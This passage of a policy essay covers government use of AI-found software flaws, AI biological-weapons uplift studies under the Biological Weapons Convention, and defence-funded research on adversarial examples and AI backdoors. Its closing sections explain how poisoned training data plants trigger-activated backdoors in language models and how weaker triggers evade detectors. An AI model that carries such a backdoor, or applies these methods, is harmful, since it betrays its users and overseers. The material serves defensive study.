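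Schlangen points out that neither the order nor the fact sheet CISA issued in August settles who may delay telling a software maker about a flaw. The article proposes that Congress require Gold Eagle to record where each flaw came from and to notify makers immediately by default. An agency that wanted a delay would have to take the case to the VEP. Recording the source would help because the VEP's exemptions depend on it, and a company and an independent researcher may report the same flaw on the same day. The proposal would still send the hardest cases to a board on which intelligence agencies vote. It also would not prevent an agency from notifying the maker immediately and using the flaw while the maker works on the patch.

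The clearinghouse has limited power to keep a flaw secret from the software's maker, since a company that reports one can normally tell the maker too. The greater risk is that security agencies get early notice of flaws they could exploit. A central store of unpatched flaws would also be a valuable target for foreign spies. When Gold Eagle launched, its administrators were still building a system to share information about flaws without leaks.

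There are also doubts about whether Gold Eagle will work at all. Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government's promises were overblown, though they thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle also relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. That law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and the White House official said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

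In the month Gold Eagle launched, the NSA joined CISA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan in publishing advice for software suppliers on handling reports from outside researchers (Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*). The US government has published nothing comparable on what its own agencies may do with flaws they receive through Gold Eagle.

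### When the NSA finds the flaw itself

An agency with access to a developer's model can look for flaws itself instead of waiting for someone to report them. The best-documented example is the NSA's use of Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in Microsoft software, which officials described to Bloomberg in the spring. eWeek notes that the agency was also scanning its own systems, which almost certainly run Microsoft products, so it had a good defensive reason to search, whatever else it did with the results.

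Microsoft had the same model, Mythos. A ProPublica article that Techdirt republished describes a company presentation from May showing that the model had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April alone. The model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them, and a manager told engineers they were in "a mad dash" to close the gap.

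If both organisations had found the same SharePoint flaw in April, the NSA would have gained no lasting secret, but it could have used the flaw until Microsoft wrote a patch and customers installed it. Microsoft's backlog would have lengthened that period even if the NSA never decided to withhold anything.

The VEP would apply more clearly to a flaw that only the NSA found, and the default would be to disclose it to Microsoft. Even then, the report would join a long queue at Microsoft, and the published charter doesn't stop the agency from using a flaw between the report and the patch. The public doesn't know whether either case occurred.

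### How soon others find the same flaw

Healey and Daniel argue in their September article that AI will soon find so many software flaws that the United States must change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations and move beyond the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). They don't treat offensive operations as illegitimate, noting that most governments carry them out to protect themselves, steal secrets or disrupt adversaries. They also recall that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to disclose them.

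Published figures support the concern that AI could find more flaws than the VEP can review carefully. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the VEP in all of fiscal year 2023, while Mythos found 231 critical or important bugs in one Microsoft product in a month. Microsoft's own discoveries don't go through the VEP, but an agency using the same model could find a similar number that would. If agencies submitted hundreds of flaws, officials would probably have to approve most recommendations without much scrutiny to meet the VEP's five-day deadline.

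Speed may be a bigger problem than volume. Suppose the chance of rediscovery is 10% a month. By the formula used for the older yearly rates, the chance that others have found the flaw within a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.10)^12 = 72%

At this rate, others would find half of the kept flaws in under seven months and nearly three-quarters before the board's first yearly review. These figures depend heavily on the monthly rate, as the table shows.

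| Chance of rediscovery in any one month | Within six months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (close to RAND's estimate from before these models) | 3% | 6% |
| 2% | 11% | 22% |
| 5% | 26% | 46% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% |
| 20% | 74% | 93% |

The 10% figure is an assumption. Nobody has published a measured rate for flaws that AI can find, and the available evidence conflicts.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that keeping flaws secret has lost much of its value. He says language models are as good as almost any security researcher and attackers can run them as easily as maintainers can, so an attacker doesn't need to read a report to learn of a flaw. He concedes that not everyone has the best models yet, but expects openly available ones to catch up within one to three months.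 If he is right, an agency that keeps a flaw secret is mostly hiding it from the people who would fix it.

Echo's test seems to show the opposite. Three models, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3, searched the same code with the same software around them. Of the 121 issues they found, 100 appeared in only one model's results, 20 in two models' results, and one in all three.

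The overlap looks larger to someone who already holds a flaw. Some issues appear in two or three models' lists, and counting each appearance separately gives 143 findings. Of those, 43 (30%) also appeared in at least one other model's list. The chance that one particular other model had found the same issue was about 16%. That is low for a single search, but many people search popular software for flaws. If each new search had an independent 16% chance, ten searches would find the flaw 83% of the time.

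The true figure would be lower because real searches aren't independent, since a flaw that is hard for one model to find is often hard for others. But Echo's searches were cheap. The most expensive, with Mythos, cost about $303, while the GLM-5.3 search cost about $22 and still found validated issues that Mythos missed. A government or a well-funded criminal group could search the same code many times. Valsorda and Echo can therefore both be right. Two searches may find few of the same flaws, but so many people are looking that someone may find most of them before long.

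The flaws that agencies keep are probably harder to find than average, which lowers the rate at which others find them, and an agency with an unreleased model may find flaws that no public model can. But that advantage lasts only until a comparable model comes out. The risk that someone else finds a kept flaw may then jump, so the steady monthly rate in the formula is only a rough guide. RAND's older data suggested that a flaw became safer to keep the longer nobody else found it, but years of failed searches by people are much weaker evidence of whether the next model will find it.

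Others also rediscover a flaw faster once information about it leaks, as the maintainer's experience with a mere hint shows. An agency can give such a hint just by using the flaw.

The rediscovery rate for flaws that current models can find is therefore probably well above RAND's figure, though 10% a month remains a guess. A higher rate makes a flaw that an agency keeps secret less valuable and more dangerous, because someone else, possibly an enemy, will soon find it too. That strengthens the case for disclosure, but it could also lead an agency to use each flaw quickly and rely on its model to find the next one.

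The cryptographer Matthew Green expects that companies could use AI to find and patch flaws continuously, leaving fewer for governments to exploit (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). That depends on companies fixing flaws as fast as models find them, which Microsoft was failing to do in May. Melissa Hathaway calls for investment in automated repair for this reason, and warns that China also has AI that can find flaws (abstract in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Schneier on Security, 2026).

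### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Some weaknesses extend beyond any one product, so no single maker can patch them. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to replace the affected methods with post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and was designed to resist quantum computers.

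The companies told the US government first, reporting the weaknesses "promptly" and then consulting officials closely about "what to disclose and when". They haven't disclosed which algorithms are affected, what methods they used or exactly when they found the weaknesses. Anthropic had been more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Those attacks did not affect systems in use.

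The public first heard of the new weaknesses from the government, on 2 December. According to Zorz's *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed* (2026), the NSA told organisations that run national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once. It described the discoveries as "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, a joint notice from the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if only a rich government could afford the attack and used it against a few valuable targets.

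There is a good case for withholding the methods, because replacing cryptography takes far longer than installing a patch. The two companies hope to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and under the NSA's existing timetable, owners of national security systems have until the end of 2030 to phase out old equipment. Publishing the attack now would help anyone who could carry it out before then. The companies also say that laboratories in other countries may make the same discoveries. There is some support for this, since both companies made theirs within months of each other, although they didn't say whether they had found the same weakness.

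The NSA's warning is also evidence that it didn't simply keep the discovery for spying. Foreign governments can read the warning too, and any that switch to post-quantum cryptography will be harder to spy on. But officials had the information for an unknown period before the public warning. The NSA employs some of the world's best codebreakers, who might need only a general description to reconstruct an attack.

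The companies didn't say how much technical detail they gave the government, which agencies received it, or whether any conditions limited its use. The VEP may not have applied, because it deals with flaws in products and this is a weakness in mathematics that many products share. The NSA may also have already known about the weakness. If the agency could use it, it might be able to read encrypted messages it intercepted and stored years ago, and moving to new cryptography won't protect those.

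## Government tests of AI help with biological weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention

Governments openly defend hacking foreign networks, but nearly all have promised never to have biological weapons. They still want to know whether an AI model could help someone make one. To find out, testers have to ask the model for that help and judge whether its answers would work.

### What the Convention bans

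The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN disarmament office. Under Article I, members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep:

- germs and toxins, unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify the type and the quantity
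- weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use germs or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict

A laboratory may therefore keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not a tonne. The ban on weapons and equipment has no matching exception for peaceful purposes. The article doesn't mention research, and the Convention never defines defensive work.

The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspectors. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that a country that suspects another of cheating can only ask the UN Security Council to investigate, which the paper calls "a political nonstarter". The Soviet Union joined the Convention and then employed tens of thousands of people to turn anthrax, smallpox and plague into weapons, while insisting that the work was defensive.

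### Three secret American projects

Threat characterization is research in which scientists study, and sometimes make, a weapon or its parts to learn what defenders face. The United States has allowed some of it since 1969, when President Nixon gave up biological weapons. Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment* describes two White House memos that set the rules. The 1969 memo permitted research into the "offensive aspects" of germs where defenders needed it. The 1975 memo permitted "vulnerability studies" but didn't mention creating new germs or developing ways to turn them into weapons.

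In the New York Times on 4 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed three secret projects.

| Project | Agency | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | CIA | Built part of a Soviet-designed bomblet for spreading germs and tested it with harmless substitutes |
| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon | Built a small germ factory from equipment on general sale and ran it with harmless substitutes |
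| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | Planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain from Russia, to see whether the American vaccine still worked |

Each project addressed a real worry. The CIA had reports that at least one country was trying to buy the bomblets, and the agency's spies had failed to obtain one. American officials had spent years asking Russia for the anthrax strain without getting it. Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, told reporters the same day that the Convention allows small quantities of a germ for defensive study. She said that lawyers had reviewed the work and that nobody in the US government had yet made the strain (U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001)). Another official told the Times that the Convention permitted defensive research on germ munitions as well as microbes.

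Officials had privately disagreed about the bomblet. One from the State Department argued that the ban on weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it. Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, reaches the same view from the treaty's wording. He argues that a person's purpose can justify having a germ, but that the rule on equipment depends on what the equipment was designed to do. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. On this reading, Clear Vision probably broke the Convention and the legality of Bacchus is doubtful, while Jefferson is easier to defend because it addressed a known threat and involved a gram or less of bacteria.

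The government could argue that the makers of the CIA's copy designed it for measurement, because it had no fuse and could not have worked as a bomb. But that argument would also let a country build most of a weapon one part at a time, which a ban on equipment is meant to prevent. Enemark adds that US criminal law, unlike the treaty, makes an exception for delivery systems with a peaceful purpose, which may explain why government lawyers were confident. No international body is responsible for settling the question.

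James Leonard, who led the American team that negotiated the Convention, called the research "foolish, but not illegal" when the Times described it to him. He objected mainly to the secrecy. But Enemark cites him as saying that the negotiators never meant to allow delivery devices for defence, which is hard to reconcile with his view that Clear Vision was not illegal.

Leonard later joined in criticising plans for a new biodefence laboratory, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC). *Biodefense crossing the line* (Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel, 2016), a commentary written in 2004, drew attention to a talk by the centre's deputy director, George Korch. His slides summed up its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark points out that the same words would describe an offensive programme. A colleague of Korch's said the centre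 would not make germs more dangerous for "what-if" studies, but might have to examine a modified germ if validated information showed that someone else had made one.

Defensive work on biological weapons has turned into offensive work before. In a history of the American programme, Okutani (2007) finds that secret threat assessment between 1941 and 1969 led to the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States had not yet renounced such weapons, however, so its officials could turn the research into an arsenal without breaking a treaty ban on possession.

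### What tests of AI models leave behind

Tests of an AI model raise the same legal question at several points, depending on how close they come to making something.

Question sets are the cheapest test and the furthest removed from making a weapon. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the sets had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat those scores on three. Assignment was only partly random, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so a more skilled user could probably have achieved better results with them.

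Scale AI and SecureBio ran this study, which left sets of questions, the correct answers and each model's score. Some of the sets are private. The answers are the sensitive part, since a developer could use them to train a model to solve such problems. But Article I doesn't cover a list of answers, because it is not a germ or a weapon.

In expert red-teaming, biologists or weapons specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge whether it is correct. This can uncover a serious failure quickly, but without a comparison group it can't show how much the model adds to what a person could find anyway. The transcripts may be more useful to a weapon-maker than the model itself, because an expert has marked which advice is wrong. The developer normally keeps them, but if government specialists run the tests using classified knowledge, their agency may keep the transcripts and tell the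 developer little more than the overall conclusion. Such tests produce only information. A state would come closer to breaching the Convention if its specialists used the model to improve a weapon design they meant to build, because the Convention bans developing a weapon as well as having one.

In planning studies, participants write out a plan for an attack, and researchers compare those who had an AI model with those who didn't. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent one, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. In it, 527 people with a little scientific training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In biology, 49 people had an unreleased model from the start, 45 had only the internet, and another 45 began with the internet and revised their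 plans with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Biological plans showed no such improvement. Graders rated 19% of the model-assisted biological plans as containing expert-level instruction but thought very few would lead to mass casualties. Radiological plans did improve materially. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when the researchers retested it.

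Other planning studies are too small to support firm conclusions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices used either Beam, an AI model then awaiting release, or the Chinese model Kimi K3. The developer wanted to know whether Beam would add to the help already available elsewhere. Kimi's users scored higher, but one of them earned about 85% of the group's combined score, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

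The Amazon study produced more than 180 biological attack plans, counting revisions, and experts graded each stage, so anyone who has the file can pick out the best plans. A student who writes a plan for an imaginary attacker isn't developing a weapon, but an official who chose one of those plans and ordered the materials would have started to. The Convention binds states, not companies, but US criminal law forbids anyone to develop a biological weapon.

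Laboratory trials test whether people can carry out the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked with harmless materials on tasks that imitate steps in producing a virus. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

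People with AI got further in most of the individual steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped.

One explanation was that laboratory work needs practical skill that no chatbot can teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and notebooks and found that bad advice from the models was also to blame. Under the original scoring, 56 people with AI had prepared correctly for one task, and 12 of them then succeeded at the bench. They found that only 29 had used a design that could have worked, which raises the success rate from 21% to 41%. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

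Such a trial is easy to justify under the Convention because it uses harmless materials. Skill can still transfer, because some participants leave with new experience. A state that secretly repeated the trial with a dangerous germ would face the same questions as Project Jefferson did, and would have to show that it needed that germ, in that quantity, for protection.

Finally, a model can design genetic sequences. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents did better than the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at getting past the screening meant to catch dangerous DNA orders. Such a test leaves behind computer files that DNA companies can use to improve their screening, but that an attacker can also use to see what the screening misses.

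Nobody can be sure that a designed germ would work until someone makes it. Making it turns a design file into a biological agent, and Article I covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production". A laboratory could argue that it needs a tiny amount to test a vaccine. That argument is harder to accept when no opponent is known to have the germ, because the laboratory would have created the threat.

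Nearly all these studies tested novices, because developers and governments worry about terrorists with little training. The studies provide far less evidence about how much a model would help microbiologists in a state laboratory, which is what matters if the fear is that a government will use its own tests for offence.

### Classified tests, and the contrast with hacking

Little is public about biological tests that governments run in secret. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department assigned CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations of AI models, including on biosecurity. But neither CAISI nor the developers whose models it tests have published enough about any classified biological test for outsiders to judge what the testers asked, what they kept or who else received it.

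Some of this secrecy is justified. Detailed results would show a terrorist which model to use and which questions it answers well. Government experts also know things about weapons that they can't share with a company. They can still help the company without publishing the details, as the Energy Department did when it worked with Anthropic on a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. The danger is also real. In September, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026)).

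There is no public evidence that any government has used a biological test of an AI model to build a weapon. In hacking, by contrast, current and former officials have described how the NSA tested Claude Mythos against foreign rivals' networks, and some defended the testing. An official could not defend an equivalent use of biological tests in the same way, because Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention makes no exception for deterrence, retaliation or keeping up with China.

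The practical gain is also smaller than with software exploits, which can work as soon as a model has written them. A plan or a genetic sequence is useless without a laboratory, skilled people and a way to spread the germ. A government would have to rebuild a weapons programme, and hide it, before its test results were of much use for attack. The legal ban is a reason to think offensive use is unlikely, but it doesn't rule it out, because the Soviet Union hid such a programme for years.

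### What a rival sees

A foreign government that learns of secret American tests knows only that specialists are asking AI models how to make biological weapons. Both a defensive and an offensive programme would do this, and the government can't read the transcripts or look inside the laboratory to tell which it is. Tucker calls this a "biological security dilemma", in which states respond to each other's capabilities because intentions are hard to judge.

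A calculation with invented numbers shows how secrecy feeds suspicion. Suppose a rival starts with a 10% belief that the American programme is offensive. It expects an offensive programme to hide its tests 90% of the time, and a defensive one 30% of the time. After it discovers secret tests, its belief should rise to:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 25%

If the rival had found open tests instead, its belief should have fallen to about 2%. But if it thinks defensive and offensive programmes hide their tests equally often, secrecy is not evidence either way and its belief stays at 10%. The damage from secrecy therefore depends on what other countries normally publish. A cautious government might begin work of its own even at a 25% chance, and American officials would then find that work suspicious.

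American officials have reasoned this way themselves. Some Clinton officials admitted to the Times that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had run the three projects. Enemark cites a 2005 State Department report that treated Chinese military research on airborne germs as a possible sign of weapons work, even though the scientists had published it.

The evidence that suspicion leads to an arms race is weaker. Brugger, in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, found that other governments said little about the 2001 disclosures, though the attacks of 11 September came a week later and may have distracted them. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, growth in American biodefence research appears to have encouraged more of it abroad. Some of the growth abroad might have happened anyway, since other countries had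 the same fears about terrorism.

AI tests could make the problem worse because they need no special building or equipment that a satellite or visitor could spot. But a rival that sees no sign of large-scale production or delivery systems has some reason to believe that the tests are not part of a weapons program.

### Ways to reduce the suspicion

Members of the Convention already exchange yearly declarations about their biodefence work. The United States left the three secret projects out of its own, which damaged its credibility because it had held up its declarations as a model. Tucker proposes that it list every project, including classified ones, without technical details that would help an attacker. For AI, members could declare which agency ran classified biological tests, what kind they were, and whether anyone made a germ or a sequence of DNA. This would take little effort and reveal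 little sensitive information. But nobody checks the declarations, and a country with an offensive programme can file a false one.

Outside review would make false declarations riskier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007), the Department of Homeland Security, which ran the center, checked its research against the Convention before the research began. A separate compliance office and a group of senior officials, all from the department, did the checking, and the head of the department decided if the group could not agree. Critics wanted other departments or the White House to take part, because an agency's own lawyers may feel pressure to approve what it wants to do. Independent scientists would also have had trouble checking the work, because more than 95% of the final workforce was expected to need top-secret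 clearance.

Reviewers from the State Department and Congress could examine AI tests in the same way. They might stop an American agency from moving into offensive work, which would be valuable in itself, but the Russian and Chinese governments have no reason to trust these reviewers. Tucker also suggests joint research with allies and, more ambitiously, with Russia. Allied scientists would probably notice if defensive work became offensive, and some would object. Scientists from outside the alliance would reassure rivals more, but their presence would limit what the testers could ask.

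Tucker's strongest proposal was for the president to renounce creating more dangerous germs merely to see what an enemy might do, with rare exceptions for germs that another country had already made. He argues that defenders would lose little, because scientists who guess at an enemy's choices tend to imagine what they would do themselves. The rule suits AI well because models can produce far more designs than anyone could sensibly make, and testers can learn much from scoring them on a computer. A government that never makes a design may not learn whether it is a real danger or a harmless mistake, but for most designs that seems better than creating the germ to find out.

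The United States has also proposed using AI to enforce the Convention. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to build an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He didn't explain how it would work. Such a system might search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme. The results could help inspectors decide where to look, but the Convention has no inspectorate.

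The proposal had not produced a working system by December 2026. That month, Secretary-General António Guterres told members meeting in Geneva that the Convention provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement to control the use of AI to make biological weapons as "disconnected from reality".

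AI could help with verification by sorting through more records than people can read. It would have more trouble determining intent, the question that made Clear Vision and Jefferson so hard to assess even for officials who knew exactly what the scientists had done. Its developers would also have to train it to recognize weapons work, so other countries would want to know who held the model and what else they used it for.

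## Defence-funded research on fooling and sabotaging AI models

Armed forces use AI models to pick out tanks in drone footage, steer vehicles and spot intruders on their networks. An enemy can try to fool these models, or sabotage them before they enter service, so defence and intelligence agencies pay researchers to study such attacks. This research covers attacks on AI models, not the use of AI for hacking. No equivalent of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids attacks on an opponent's AI, so a government that learned how to fool its own drones could openly use the same methods on foreign ones.

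### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Write x for the input, y for the right answer, δ for the change and L for the size of the model's error. The attacker's problem is:

maximise L(x + δ, y), with no part of δ larger than ε

The limit ε keeps the change small enough that a person wouldn't notice it, or wouldn't care.

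A very simple classifier shows why small changes to an image can fool a model. Suppose it takes four measurements from an image, each between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 1.2. A positive score means "tank" and a negative score means "school bus". The attacker may change each measurement by up to 0.1.

| Measurement | Original value | Weight | Value after the attack |
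|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | −1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.3 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Score | 0.5 (tank) | | −0.3 (school bus) |

The attacker lowers the measurements that have positive weights and raises the others, so every change reduces the score. The total drop is 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8.

An attacker can change many more numbers in a real image. If an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the score by 1. Random noise of the same size typically moves it by about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out. A model can therefore work well on blurry or noisy images and still fail against an attacker.

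The change can also be a physical object. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes Matt Turek of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, as saying that stickers could make a model mistake a tank for a school bus.

A standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on the worst altered version of each example:

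choose the weights that minimise the average, over all examples, of the largest L(x + δ, y) that an allowed δ can cause

The developer has to solve the attacker's problem before starting on the defence. This is easy for the simple classifier, because its worst possible score is its ordinary score minus ε times the total size of its weights. A second classifier with weights of 1, 0, 2 and 0 that subtracts 1.1 also gives this tank a score of 0.5. The attacker can lower that score by only 0.3, so the classifier still answers "tank". Adversarial training pushes a model towards weights like these. But the second classifier ignores two measurements that might have helped it with ordinary images.

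Large neural networks have no such formula, so the developer repeatedly runs an attack program during training to search for harmful changes. If the program is weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks. A good defence therefore requires the best attack program available, and that program would also work on any other model the developer could get a copy of.

### Neural trojans

A neural trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that someone plants in a model to be set off by a trigger. The most common way to plant one is to poison the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the wrong answer. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that a saboteur can also change the model's weights directly or hide the trojan in its architecture. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests miss the trojan.

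Suppose the simple classifier has a fifth measurement, the brightness of one corner of the image, which is 0 in all ordinary pictures. A saboteur has trained the model to give this measurement a weight of −5. Tests on ordinary pictures would not reveal the sabotage. But the clearest possible tank scores only 3.8, so the model would label any tank a school bus if that corner were bright.

Some detectors find trojans by trigger inversion, which means working backwards to the trigger. They search for the smallest change that gives the same wrong answer on many different inputs:

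minimise (error in reaching the chosen wrong answer) + λ × (size of the trigger)

The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small triggers. In the example, no change to any one of the first four measurements can make the model label the clearest tank a bus, but a change to the fifth can. This difference is a strong sign of sabotage.

If the search succeeds, the defender has the trigger. An agency that ran the same search on an opponent's model would have a working attack, even if nobody had planted a trojan in the model. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", which are false shortcuts that clean models learn from their training data, such as always linking cows with grass. Attackers can potentially exploit these just like planted triggers.

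The main alternative is weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It indicates how suspicious a model is but doesn't reveal a trojan's trigger, so it is much less useful to an attacker. A saboteur could still use it to check whether a new trojan would escape notice.

### GARD and TrojAI

DARPA announced its programme on adversarial examples, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in February 2019. Existing defences protected models only against particular attacks specified in advance, and DARPA (2019) wanted a new generation of defences that would work more widely. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quotes DARPA's view that the field was "increasingly pessimistic" and that defences might be much harder to develop than attacks.

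The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, its last year, and nothing for 2025. Intel, which led one of the teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described their part as a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort.

GARD's researchers released much of their work openly. DARPA's *GARD* lists a testbed called Armory, a collection of images for studying attacks with printed patches, training material from Google, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). DARPA (2021) explains that ART began outside the programme as a way for academics to share tools, and that it covers poisoning and model theft as well as adversarial examples. Armory takes its attacks from ART, according to ExecutiveGov (2021), so anyone who downloads the testbed also gets the attacks. MeriTalk reported that GARD's manager defended this openness by comparing it to cryptography, where letting people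 "take a run at things" had improved the technology. DARPA also passed some of the tools, which Turek described as defences, to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which spreads AI across the armed forces.

In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI, a programme on finding trojans in AI models. IARPA extended it in 2022 to cover removing trojans as well. Research teams received batches of models, some clean and some with trojans, and built software to tell them apart. NIST ran a public leaderboard, and the programme released its datasets.

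TrojAI began with image classifiers and moved on to language models. Some rounds used models that detect malicious PDF files or the traffic hackers send to computers they control. A trojan in such a model would let an intruder's traffic pass unnoticed, which is what a spy agency would want from a foreign network's defences. The testers had to plant such trojans before anyone could practise finding them.

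Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful method, especially as models grew. Weight analysis was quicker but weaker on large models. In one round on language models, where triggers had to work more than 95% of the time, the four best teams' detectors separated clean from trojaned models perfectly. When the same detectors were tested on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. The sample is small, but it suggests that a saboteur could avoid detection by settling for a trigger that sometimes fails.

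The programme also found that detectors built for images often fail on language, and that nobody can be sure they have completely removed a trojan. It did not test models with more than about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so it offers little direct evidence about today's leading systems.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

One of the most widely discussed studies of poisoning came from Anthropic, the government safety institute AISI, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In October 2025 they reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the trained models produced gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase.

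Surprisingly, larger models didn't need more poisoned documents. The largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up a far smaller share of it. Earlier researchers had usually measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which poisoning 0.1% of the data had effects that lasted through later safety training. For a model trained on billions of documents, 0.1% would mean millions of poisoned ones, while almost anyone could put 250 on the web.

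A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance to its users but doesn't help anyone spy on them. The study doesn't establish that 250 documents could plant something more useful to an attacker, such as a habit of writing insecure code, or that the number stays the same for much larger models. The partners published their main result, so any GCHQ hackers who heard of it through AISI gained little that foreign hackers couldn't also read. Developers learned that they must look for very small amounts of poisoned data.

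GARD's results and most of TrojAI's are now old, but the problems they addressed remain unsolved. In their review of other work, Reese and colleagues report that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors from test models, and that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour. Language models also remain vulnerable to deceptive prompts, the closest equivalent to putting a sticker on a tank to fool an image recognition system. Even OpenAI's Astra model still complies with some disguised requests for hacking help.

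### SABER

DARPA's newer programme is much closer to offensive work. In March 2025 the agency invited proposals for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which is to build a red team that attacks the US military's own AI-enabled vehicles and drones. DARPA justifies this by saying that nobody knows how vulnerable these machines are. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers had tested attacks on AI under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and nobody had demonstrated them in operational settings.

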